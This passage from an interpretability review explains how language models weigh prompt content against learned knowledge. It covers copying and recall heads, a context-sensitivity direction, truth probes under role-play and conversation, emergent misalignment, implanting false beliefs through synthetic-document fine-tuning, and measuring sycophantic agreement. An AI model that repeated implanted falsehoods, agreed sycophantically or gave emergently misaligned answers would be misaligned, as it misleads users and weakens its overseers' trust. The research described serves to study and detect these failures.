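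Even less support from the prompt may be enough to make a model repeat a misconception, because the weights can support both answers. Recall might add 5.0 to the score for "all of their brains" and 4.5 to the score for "10% of their brains". A leaflet in the prompt that favours the myth by slightly more than half a point would then change the answer. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) calls such disagreements within the weights "intra-memory conflict".

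However, the scores can mislead about causes. Later components take the output of earlier ones as input, so changing one component can also change what others contribute. As with truth directions, showing what a component does requires an intervention.

### Components that copy and components that recall

Each layer has several attention heads, which compute their own attention weights in parallel. When the current text resembles an earlier passage, some heads attend to the word that came next in that passage and raise its score, which makes the model more likely to copy it. When the model recalls a fact from training, it seems that early layers first add related facts at the position of the subject, such as "Poland", and later attention heads then carry the relevant one to the end of the text.

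Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for individual attention heads that promoted either the learned answer or the one in the prompt. They paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about that country's capital. They computed how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b raised the score of the false capital relative to the true one. One head in layer 15 consistently raised the relative score of the true capital, and one in layer 19 raised that of the false capital.

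Multiplying the output of the layer-15 head by −0.7 made the model give the prompt's answer in 86.2% of cases, up from 26%, and the memorised answer in 4%, down from 43%. The negative multiplier makes the head work against the answer it used to support, which is a stronger change than switching the head off. The result therefore shows that this one head can control the answer, but not that the model normally depends on it to that extent. Strengthening the same head had a smaller effect, raising the share of memorised answers only to about 50%.

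This head doesn't detect truth. The words it promotes most strongly are mostly geographical. When Yu and colleagues tested the same change on CounterFact, which covers many other subjects, both kinds of answer became less common and other answers more common.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts, with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) favoured the false word in 96% of cases. Two attention heads favoured the correct word by attending to "Google" and lowering its score, rather than raising the score of "Apple". Multiplying these heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. So weaker copying can lead a model to the correct answer with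 no change in how strongly it recalls the fact.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and found two problems with the prompts. GPT-2 small answered only 5,179 of the original 10,000 correctly even without the false statement, so in the rest the false statement had less learned knowledge to compete with. More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and many of the product names, such as "Honda Aviator", contain the answer. After filtering, the main results held for GPT-2 and Pythia, though strengthening the two GPT-2 heads worked much less well on other subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential heads raised the share of correct answers only from 15% to 22%. The larger model may use more heads for this, or the method may fail to find the important ones.

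Labels such as "memory head" therefore describe what a head does with a certain kind of prompt. Heads can even exchange roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, according to 2025 research by Li and colleagues cited in *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026).

### A direction that shifts the balance

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found something closer to a switch between the prompt and what the model had learned. They fine-tuned the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that contained a false claim, such as that Paris is in England, and an instruction either to rely on the context or to ignore it. The model passed a test item only if it gave the context's answer when told to rely on the context and the learned answer when told to ignore it.

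To find where the model chooses between the prompt and what it learned, researchers inserted attention outputs from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Doing this in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, but the answer became visible in the activations only at around layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to encode which source to use, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer from it.

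The researchers then searched layer 16 for a single direction that carried this choice. If u is that direction, scaled to length one, and h is the activation, they replaced h with

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu.

The first two terms remove h's component along u, and the third adds a chosen amount, c. With c = 6 the model followed the context, and with c = −6 it followed its learned knowledge. The fine-tuned model passed 83% of the test items this way without a written instruction, compared with 95% with one. The same direction worked in the assistant model before fine-tuning, which passed 73%. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

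This is compatible with the way scores add up, because the direction changes what the later layers add. The direction is unrelated to whether a claim is true. At one setting the model places Paris in England, and at the other it would presumably repeat any misconception it had learned. The method worked best when the model could copy the answer from the context, and less well when it had to use the false claim in a further calculation. Behavioural tests suggest that when the prompt doesn't specify which source to use, the setting depends on some surprising details.

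### What makes one answer win

Fouilhé and colleagues trace the study of these conflicts to Longpre and colleagues, who described them formally in 2021. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that models are much more likely to accept false evidence when it is presented coherently. To see which factors matter in newer models, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, from GPT-2 and Pythia to Qwen3 and Ministral-3. They also tested facts about athletes, books, companies and official languages.

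A model should be harder to mislead about facts it has learned well. The researchers didn't measure confidence directly, but used how often a country's name appears in ordinary text as a rough substitute. Pythia-12B gave the true capital in 10.9% of cases for the rarest tenth of countries and in 74.5% for the most common tenth. Only 17 of the 31 models clearly showed this pattern. Qwen3-14B almost never gave the true capital for either rare or common countries, which left little variation for frequency to explain. This is only part of the reason, because the base version of the same model gave the true capital in about a quarter of cases and frequency still made no difference. The researchers suggest that Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens compared with Pythia's 300 billion, may have learned even the rare capitals well. Their measure of frequency may also be a poor match for Qwen3's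 training text.

Larger models relied more on learned knowledge overall, partly because the small models hadn't learned the relevant facts. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name any of the books' authors even when the prompt contained no false statement, so when they followed the prompt, the false statement didn't displace a correct answer.

The evidence on whether believable errors are more persuasive is less direct, partly because similarity between two words is a crude measure of how plausible a claim is. Ortu and colleagues found that models gave the correct word more often when it was similar in meaning to the false one. The sum of scores may explain this. If the vectors for "Google" and "Apple" are similar, a head that copies the false word "Google" also raises the score of the correct word "Apple", so copying gives the false word less of an advantage. Yu and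 colleagues found that models were less likely to adopt a false capital if it was a well-known city such as Beijing, perhaps because the models had learned more firmly which country that city belongs to.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested repetition only on the Pythia models, where it had a very large effect. When the prompt contained the false statement twice, models of every size favoured the false capital in 85–97% of cases. A second copy of a sentence adds no evidence, but it gives the copying heads another place to attend to. Small models also copied from a sentence that denied the claim. The table shows how often four of the Pythia models favoured the false capital in the prompt, such as London, over the true one.

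| Parameters | "is London" | "is not London" |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 96% | 97% |
| 1 billion | 84% | 68% |
| 2.8 billion | 29% | 9% |
| 12 billion | 51% | 9% |

The smallest model ignored the word "not", but the largest mostly accounted for it. A short debunking in the prompt could therefore make a weak model more likely to repeat a myth.

Longer and more coherent evidence made all 31 models more likely to follow the prompt. When the researchers replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, the share of answers taken from the prompt typically rose by 19 percentage points. In the base version of Qwen3-8B, it rose from 39% to 97%. Irrelevant text could have a similar effect, so the increase is not necessarily a sensible response to better evidence. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question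 raised the share from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, though the same kind of paragraph lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more. After reading a false capital, Qwen3-14B favoured the true one in 0% of cases when the prompt asked a question with a space for the answer. It did so in 71% of cases when the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of Poland is", and in 95% when that sentence began with "Of course". The phrase "of course" may suggest that common knowledge is about to follow, while a statement followed by a question resembles a reading test, in which the answer should come from the text. But the same format can affect models differently. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced an unfinished sentence with a question, GPT-2 small's share of correct answers rose from 5% to about 50%. The unfinished sentence had almost exactly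 repeated the false one, which made copying easy.

Post-training had no consistent effect either. Compared with the base models, it reduced the share of memorised answers by an average of 13 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3. So results from one prompt format are not enough to show that a model generally follows its context. The tests also used plain text without the usual chat formatting and limited answers to ten tokens. An assistant that can reason at length before answering might do better.

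Frontier assistants can make the opposite mistake and follow a learned association when the prompt rules it out. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that excluded one of them. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist on 2.5% to 37.2% of 2,925 questions. The models made many of these errors even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. A second test used 500 everyday choices in which one option was tempting but impossible. A question might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where the short distance suggests walking but the car has to get there. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

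Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to the tempting association being more common in training text. However, their mathematical model assumes that the details in the prompt don't change the relative probability of the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the error they want to explain. The questions were also designed as traps, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often models make such errors in ordinary use. The errors do show that strong models still sometimes give a learned association too much weight.

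### False worked examples

A prompt can also mislead a model without stating any false fact, by giving worked examples with wrong answers. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) tested this with tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Every example in the misleading prompts was mislabelled in a consistent way, so all the positive sentences might be labelled "negative". After 40 such examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than after 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the label that the false examples suggested, so it was copying their pattern and not just making random errors.

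The researchers used the logit lens to read the model's preferred answer after each layer. Up to about layer 13 of GPT-J, accuracy was similar whether the examples were correct or false. After that, it kept rising with correct examples and fell with false ones. To find out what caused the fall, they removed different parts of the model after layer 16. The table shows the average accuracy on 14 sets of texts.

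| GPT-J | False examples | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Without the later layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Without the later attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Without the later position-by-position operations | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Almost all of the improvement came from removing attention, the only operation that can carry the wrong labels forward from the examples. The researchers then used a toy task with absurd labels, such as vegetables labelled "sport", to identify five heads that attended to the labels of similar earlier examples. Removing these five heads reduced the gap between true and false examples by an average of 38.9% on the 14 realistic sets, while removing five random heads barely helped.

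GPT-J's middle layers reached only 47.7% accuracy with false examples, far below the 64% they reached with correct ones, so either the false examples had already done harm by then or the answer was not yet complete. Removing the later layers improved accuracy by only about 3 points in GPT2-XL and 1 point in GPT-NeoX, and these gains could be chance. The results therefore support a weaker claim than the common interpretation that the middle layers produce the right answer and the later layers override it.

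It is also debatable whether the final answer is an error. Someone who labels 40 positive sentences "negative" may be using the words in a new way, and a model that continues the pattern would be following the examples correctly. To test whether the middle layers were simply learning the new labels, Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels with "A" and "B". The middle layers then did no better than chance, so with real words they must have been relying on the usual meanings. This explains where the better answers came from, but doesn't establish which answer the user wanted. When half the examples were correct and half were wrong, so that no new meaning fit them consistently, accuracy fell by 12 points instead of 28.

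Later research partly confirms the finding. Belrose and colleagues saw the same pattern in more models, including BLOOM-560M, using an improved logit lens with a trained conversion for each layer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that in Qwen3 and Ministral-3, as in the older models, the prompt's answer and the memorised answer clearly separate only in the second half of the layers. This matches the timing Halawi and colleagues reported, but it doesn't confirm their more interesting claim that the correct answer was ahead before the separation. The ordinary logit lens is also unreliable in early layers, so it could miss a preference that exists there.

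### When the prompt should win

A model should usually rely on the prompt over what it learned in training when the prompt contains newer information. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's world champions, who were Argentina from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. The model should also rely on the prompt when it contains a private document, such as a company's leave policy, because the model may have learned a lot about typical policies but nothing that could correct this one.

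A model needs both the prompt and what it learned in training to answer a hypothetical question. For example, someone might ask which currency shops in Paris would use if the city were in England. The model has to accept the false location for the sake of the question, then use what it has learned about England. It couldn't answer if it rejected every premise that contradicted its training, or if it used only the prompt, which doesn't name England's currency.

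A model that always followed the prompt would repeat the 10% myth after reading a leaflet for a memory course. Anyone who could place text on a web page that the model retrieves could also manipulate its answer. A model that always relied on its weights would not repeat the leaflet's claim, but it would still name Argentina as the champions if its training ended before the 2026 final. Minder and colleagues point out that even a separate rule for each document, saying whether to rely on it, would fail. If a user asks for the main argument of a newspaper opinion piece, the answer should come from the article. If the user then asks what critics would say, the model needs knowledge from outside the article, because the article may present misleading claims as established facts.

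Confidence is an unreliable way to choose between sources. A model can be very confident of an outdated fact, since text about Argentina's victory was plentiful for years, and equally confident of a popular misconception. A confident tone in a document is no more reliable. Dates help with facts that change, but a new leaflet can still contain the 10% myth.

Preferring the prompt also doesn't settle which claim to believe when the prompt contradicts itself, as search results often do. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on such conflicts and found a consistent bias towards the evidence that came first. The order of search results may reflect relevance or popularity, but it isn't a reliable sign of truth.

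The model can often report both claims instead of choosing between them. For example, it can say that the leaflet gives the figure as 10% but that brain research contradicts it. Minder and colleagues mention earlier work that trained models to give two answers to a question, one from the context and one from learned knowledge. Labelling the two answers would let a user see the conflict, but the user would still need a reason to believe one of them.

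## Whether conversation and role-play change what the model represents as true

When a prompt changes a model's answer, the model's internal true/false signal may stay the same or change too. Suppose a user has an assistant play a healer who believes in chakras, the energy centres that some spiritual traditions place along the spine. If a truth probe still gave the healer's claims low scores, it could detect falsehoods that the model states in character. If the scores rose during the role-play, they would reflect only the character's views.

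### A conversation that reverses the signal

Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B, an open assistant model, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They prepared yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. Some were about facts that no conversation should change, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has subjective conscious experiences (qualia).

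The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No" already filled in as the assistant's answer, and recorded the residual stream at that word. They could therefore see how the model represented both answers, including the one it wouldn't have given. A linear probe trained on the general questions assigns a score φ(q, a) to each question q with answer a, and the margin adds up the differences:

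margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)].

If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound in space, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it adds −5. A margin near zero means that the probe doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and a clearly negative margin means that it scores the wrong ones higher.

The first test used the children's game opposite day. In the prompt, a user announces the game and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the assistant then gets two questions wrong on purpose. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the two wrong answers. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. The researchers suspected that their probe for factual answers had learned which answer the assistant is supposed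 to give, since without the game that is also the factual answer. They therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the factual answer as factual, so the probe had to find a direction that followed the facts even when the game reversed the model's answers.

They then replayed two longer conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, the assistant discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct.

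| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The new probe's margin followed the same pattern, staying positive for general facts but becoming negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The chakras result is the clearer of the two, because whether a language model could be conscious is disputed. The reversal appeared as soon as the probe could reliably read factuality, at around layer 24 to 26, and persisted in the later layers. So the probe found no earlier, correct assessment that later layers overrode, whereas Halawi and colleagues reported that pattern in GPT-J when it was given false worked examples.

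A conversation that Gemma generated itself had a similar effect to the replayed ones. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the scores swung depending on which side was speaking. The researchers also added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user says that the assistant is under evaluation and the assistant criticises its earlier replies. This moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero. The weights were the same throughout, and it is hard to see how a model could lose and regain knowledge from one turn to the next. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the signal changes with the role the model is playing, and they don't interpret it as a change of belief.

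Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly changed after the assistant wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more with a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model under test. Stories may have less effect because the assistant only narrates the false claims in them, whereas it asserted the claims itself in the conversations. With only two stories and a handful of conversations, other differences between the texts could also be responsible.

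The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion version, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of long contexts. Burns and colleagues' label-free method was no more stable, and the directions it found often failed after a long conversation, even on general facts.

The researchers read the signal after the answer was in the text, so they couldn't easily test whether the signal causes the answer. For a steering experiment, they used a different direction, taken from the token before the answer. Adding it made Gemma answer "yes" more often in an empty conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but "no" more often after the chakras conversation. An intervention that makes a model more truthful in a short test might therefore make it less truthful in a long chat.

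### How far the direction turns

Context can also change the truth direction when nobody is playing a role. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, asked four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support a statement and to refute it, with and without a relevant text in the prompt. For each statement, they subtracted the activations just before the false reply from those just before the true one. If v₀ is this difference without the text and v₁ is the difference with it, the angle θ between them is given by

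cos θ = (v₁ · v₀) / (|v₁| |v₀|).

Once the text is present, an old probe pointing along v₀ measures a separation proportional to |v₁| cos θ. It measures half of the new separation when θ is 60 degrees and none of it at 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees, it scores the false reply above the true one. The negative margins in Gemma would correspond to θ above 90 degrees.

In all four models, the two vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers, where probes classified truth poorly. The angle between them was smallest in the middle layers, then either held steady or grew again. Texts that contradicted the model's learned knowledge turned the vector more than texts that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradicting texts turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant texts did, depending on the type of irrelevant text. Texts that agreed with the model's knowledge had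 no such extra effect.

Context also often made the vector longer. In Llama's last layer, its squared length was 1.01 to 1.34 times as large with the relevant text as without it. So the model may separate true from false replies more strongly with context, even though a probe trained without context detects the separation less well.

These measurements don't show that the models changed their assessment of any statement. Each prompt told the model whether to support or refute the statement, so part of the vector may represent agreeing and disagreeing. The angles also weren't consistently related to changes in the output probabilities of "True" and "False". Some of the texts meant to contradict what the models knew may not have done so, because the dataset was designed for larger models, which may have known more.

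### Playing a historical character

Sturgeon, Africa and Black got a different result in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. Their 15 characters were ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical members of an era. For each character, they generated 120 claims that people of the time would have believed and 120 on matching topics that those people would have rejected. All these claims are false today, so a role should affect the two groups differently only if the probe responds to what the character believes.

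The researchers induced the roles in four ways. They described the character in a system prompt, put up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life in the prompt without naming the person, fine-tuned models on 300 replies in character, or used Open Character Training, the most intensive method. Open Character Training starts from a short description of a character's voice and worldview. The model first learns to prefer replies that fit the description, then trains on self-descriptions written in character. With the system prompt alone, Llama 3.3 70B answered as the character every time it was asked questions such as where it was born.

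The researchers trained the truth probe on simple true and false statements and applied it at the last token of each claim. To compare models, they rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. After fine-tuning on in-character replies, scores for the false claims of the era rose by only 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen 3 8B. In Llama, they reached 0.43, while true claims accepted in that era scored 0.86.

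The false claims' score rose by 0.05 to 0.43, so it had started at about 0.38, well above the average for false statements. Claims that people of the time would have rejected had similar scores, so the high starting score doesn't show that Llama half accepted the false claims. The probe may just respond differently to claims about, say, the aether than to the simple statements it was trained on.

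However, with all four methods, false claims that the character would have believed were less strongly marked as false than those the character would have rejected. The gap was 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.93 for fine-tuning on replies in character, 0.46 for the biographical questions and 0.56 for Open Character Training. These figures aren't on the scale from 0 to 1. The shift was small, and the claims stayed on the false side.

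The gap for fine-tuning also depends on the choice of probe. When the researchers trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model and used the rescaled scores, the gap was −0.029 after fine-tuning on in-character replies and 0.201 after Open Character Training. Prompting doesn't have this complication because it leaves the weights unchanged.

The models' behaviour under challenge mostly agreed with the probe. The researchers had the model assert a claim in character and then told it that many experts disagree. After fine-tuning on in-character replies, Llama defended 14.2% of the era's false beliefs and 64.9% of its true ones. It often withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the character, so it evidently didn't need to leave the role to tell the claims apart. After Open Character Training, it defended 62.3% of the false beliefs. The probe scores also predicted to some extent which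 claims a model would defend. Models defended about 7% of claims scoring one standard deviation below the average and 27% of claims scoring one standard deviation above it.

### A larger shift from harmful training

Emergent misalignment means a model behaves harmfully on many unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. Sturgeon and colleagues produced it in Llama 3.3 70B, which then gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from 0%. They scored false claims on 13 subjects before and after this training. Scores for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them rose by 0.28 in Llama and by 0.15 in Qwen 3 8B, while scores for neutral claims barely changed.

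The misaligned Llama defended 56% of the false claims in the challenge test, but only 35% of the true claims that the researchers had it assert. When later questions depended on a false claim, it reasoned from the claim 82% of the time. The truth direction had turned by about 55 degrees, so the researchers trained a new probe for the misaligned model. The original probe gave an equal or larger rise.

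The 0.05 and 0.28 figures cover different kinds of claims. The first is for beliefs of a past era, such as the aether, and the second is for claims about atrocities, whose scores moved more than those of any other kind. The two training methods may differ less in their effect on any single kind of claim, which could be checked by scoring the same claims after both. The amount of training doesn't seem to explain the difference, since character training with the same number of examples and the same settings still changed the scores less. Sturgeon and colleagues hypothesize that role-play selects a character the model can already simulate, whereas emergent misalignment alters how the model connects harm, authority and truth.

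### Why the two experiments may disagree

In Gemma, a few turns of conversation reversed the signal without any training. In Llama, the false claims stayed on the false side when the model played Darwin, even after fine-tuning. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Conversations with Gemma | Historical characters |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the probe | "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's answer | Last token of a claim in the user's message |
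| Subject | The assistant's own nature; chakras | Beliefs of a past era |
| Earlier text | A conversation in which the assistant makes unusual claims | A description of the character, or facts about the character's life |
| Comparison | The right and wrong answers to the same question | Two groups of false claims |

The position of the probe might matter because the assistant gives the answer, while someone else makes the claims in the user's message. A signal for what the current speaker would assert could then change at the assistant's answer but stay the same at the user's claims. Sturgeon and colleagues partly tested this explanation by moving the claims into the assistant's turn, which made no significant difference. They didn't read the signal at a "Yes" or "No" that answers a question, so the explanation remains open.

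The subject of the claims could matter too. When Gemma plays a character who claims to be a god, a question that begins "Do you" may be about the character, so an answer that is false for Gemma may be right for the role. That change of meaning would not explain a new score for a claim about the aether. But scores also reversed for the questions about chakras, which are presumably about chakras in general. Neither experiment used the other's claims, so the effect of the subject is also untested.

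A third possibility is that the signal changes only after the assistant has committed itself to a claim. In Gemma, the change built up over several turns. Sturgeon's prompts could also be long, but the biographical questions never touched on the disputed claims. A direct test, which neither group ran, would have an assistant defend the aether as Darwin for ten turns and would then measure the signal both in its next answer and in a new message from the user.

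Model size is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the larger Gemma models showed more reversal and Llama 3.3 70B is larger than any of them, but model family might. The comparison in the last row of the table probably matters less than it seems. A false claim with a low score could still outscore its denial if the denial scored even lower, but neither prompting nor fine-tuning on in-character replies significantly lowered the scores of modern truths that the character's era rejected.

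### Telling a model a falsehood and training it on one

Unlike a role in the prompt, synthetic document fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model then wrote news articles, textbook pages and other documents set in that world. To implant a single claim, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One such claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

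They compared this method with prompting and with a technique that edits individual facts in the weights. For prompting, they wrote 20 system prompts to be as convincing as possible and kept the best. They then measured what they call belief depth. A deep belief affects related tasks, withstands scrutiny and has an internal representation like that of genuine knowledge.

To test the first part, the researchers asked for outputs such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompted and the trained models generally used the false temperature, while direct editing mostly failed. The researchers also told the models that someone had just trained them on something false and asked them to reason from first principles. The prompted models often dropped the claim, but the trained models mostly kept it. The trained models also held on to most claims through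 four turns of debate with another model, and often tried to persuade it. Internally, the trained claims were often represented much like genuine knowledge, while the prompted claims remained distinct from it.

The trained models did not accept every false claim. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used the false law to solve physics problems but recognised it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Claims that contradict basic knowledge in this way also remained distinct from true ones in the models' internal representations. Training was much better at implanting plausible technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Popular misconceptions are probably more like these than like the false gravity law.

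*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) offers further evidence that training moves the signal. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that gave different accounts of why people use AI assistants, for example to help others or to exploit them. They took the truth direction from the unmodified model, using statements about cities and Spanish translations, along with their negations. In each copy, the account from its training documents scored as more true than the other accounts, and the result held when the researchers negated the claims. However, pretraining text probably contains less to contradict a claim about people's motives than a claim about baking temperatures, so these beliefs may have been easy to implant.

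*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* compared putting documents in the prompt with training the model on them. The documents say Qwen3 believes a claim even though the claim is false. With the documents in the prompt, the model accepted that Qwen3 held the belief but didn't adopt the claim. After training on about 20,000 of them, it asserted the claim to a moderate extent, mostly when the system prompt told it that it was Qwen3. It was less willing to assert claims that could harm a user, such as a false statement about when a toxic gas can form.

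One of the claims was a well-known misconception, that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. The trained model asserted this claim just as often when the system prompt told it that it was Claude. This fits the result Orland describes, where training on documents with explicit warnings still left models biased towards the false claims. The comparison between prompting and training isn't exact, because the prompt held at most 30,000 tokens of documents and training used millions. The system prompt may also have worked as an instruction to imitate what the model had read about Qwen3.

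### Reading a word before the model writes it

A model that follows a false prompt may still register internally that the claim is false. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, can show this in words. The logit lens can mislead because it ignores what later layers do to the residual stream. The Jacobian lens estimates their effect first. For each layer l, it uses a matrix J_l that approximates how a small change in the residual stream at that layer changes the final one:

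change in h_final ≈ J_l · (change in h_l).

The Jacobian lens multiplies the intermediate vector h_l by J_l, applies the model's final normalisation and then computes a score for every token as usual. Suppose vectors had two coordinates, and the later layers typically doubled the first and reversed the sign of the second. For h_l = (1, 1), the logit lens would compute its scores from (1, 1), and the Jacobian lens from (2, −1). If a positive second coordinate raised the score of "true" and a negative one raised the score of "false", only the Jacobian lens would correctly show "false". Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the method averages these effects over many contexts, so it finds what an activation generally disposes the model to say, which may differ from the activation's effect in a particular sentence.

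In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried combining prompting with training and used the lens to check the result. They wanted a single model that would treat any claim inside a special tag in its system prompt as its own knowledge. For each of thousands of false claims, they generated documents that assume the claim is true, then trained Qwen3-8B to predict each document after a system prompt with the claim in the tag. The test claims were not in the training data, so the model could learn to accept the tag's contents in general but could not learn the test claims themselves.

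The belief rate is the share of responses in which the model acts on the claim and never cites the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 false claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. A model can score low without rejecting the claims, because responses that follow a claim but cite its source don't count. In a related test, the original model followed 30% of the claims but mentioned the prompt in most of those cases, so its belief rate was only 8%. Part of the rise therefore comes from the trained models citing their source less often, which makes the original model more useful to a reader who wants to know where a claim came from.

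For the internal test, the researchers took the ten tokens that the lens ranked highest at each middle layer and counted how many were words like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken" in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count just after the model read the claim, before it saw a question.

| Model | Claim in the tag | Words for falsity among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | False | 0.534 |
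| Original model | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | Other false claims | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept the tag | New false claim | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept the tag | True | 0.010 |

The original model registered false claims as false as soon as it read them, even though it sometimes used them later. Training on documents about one claim nearly removed this reaction to that claim but left much of it for others. The model trained to accept the tag showed almost no reaction to any false claim inside the tag.

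The last result has at least two explanations. The model might treat the claim as true, or training might have weakened the check that would have flagged it. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When the researchers put simple false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 in the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 in the models trained to accept the tag, so the reaction had weakened outside the tag too. A lens fitted separately to each trained model showed the same pattern, which makes a measurement error less likely. But the lens only detects content that the model is close to putting into words, so a low count for "false" doesn't show that the model represents the claim as true. Sutradhar and Roger didn't check this with a truth probe.

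The original model maintained a false claim through two objections from a user in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the model trained to accept the tag. The lens also distinguished the two models, but within the trained model, its count for a particular claim did not predict how often the model maintained that claim (the correlation was 0.03).

Sutradhar and Roger use "believe" to mean that a model behaves as if a claim were true. They warn that their test claims came from the same generator as the training claims. After training on 4,000 false claims, the belief rate reached only about 0.6 on claims from two public datasets, compared with about 0.76 on their own test claims. They also tried rewarding the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate, but they point out that the model may just have learned not to mention its source. The method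 worked less well on a larger model. After training, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the claims about 90% of the time, but it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so it still mostly treated them as information from the prompt.

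## What happens inside a model when a user states a wrong opinion

Most people who tell an assistant something false simply mention what they think, such as "I believe we use only 10% of our brains", and then ask a question, rather than setting up a role-play or putting the claim in a system prompt. The assistant may agree with them even if it would have answered correctly without knowing their view.

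### Measuring sycophantic agreement

Agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts replies by whether they agree with the user and whether they are correct. The table applies these two criteria to the subtraction 18 − 12.

| | Correct reply | Wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | Genuine agreement (user: 6, model: 6) | Sycophantic agreement (user: 5, model: 5) |
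| Disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement (user: 5, model: 6) | Incorrect disagreement (user: 6, model: 5) |

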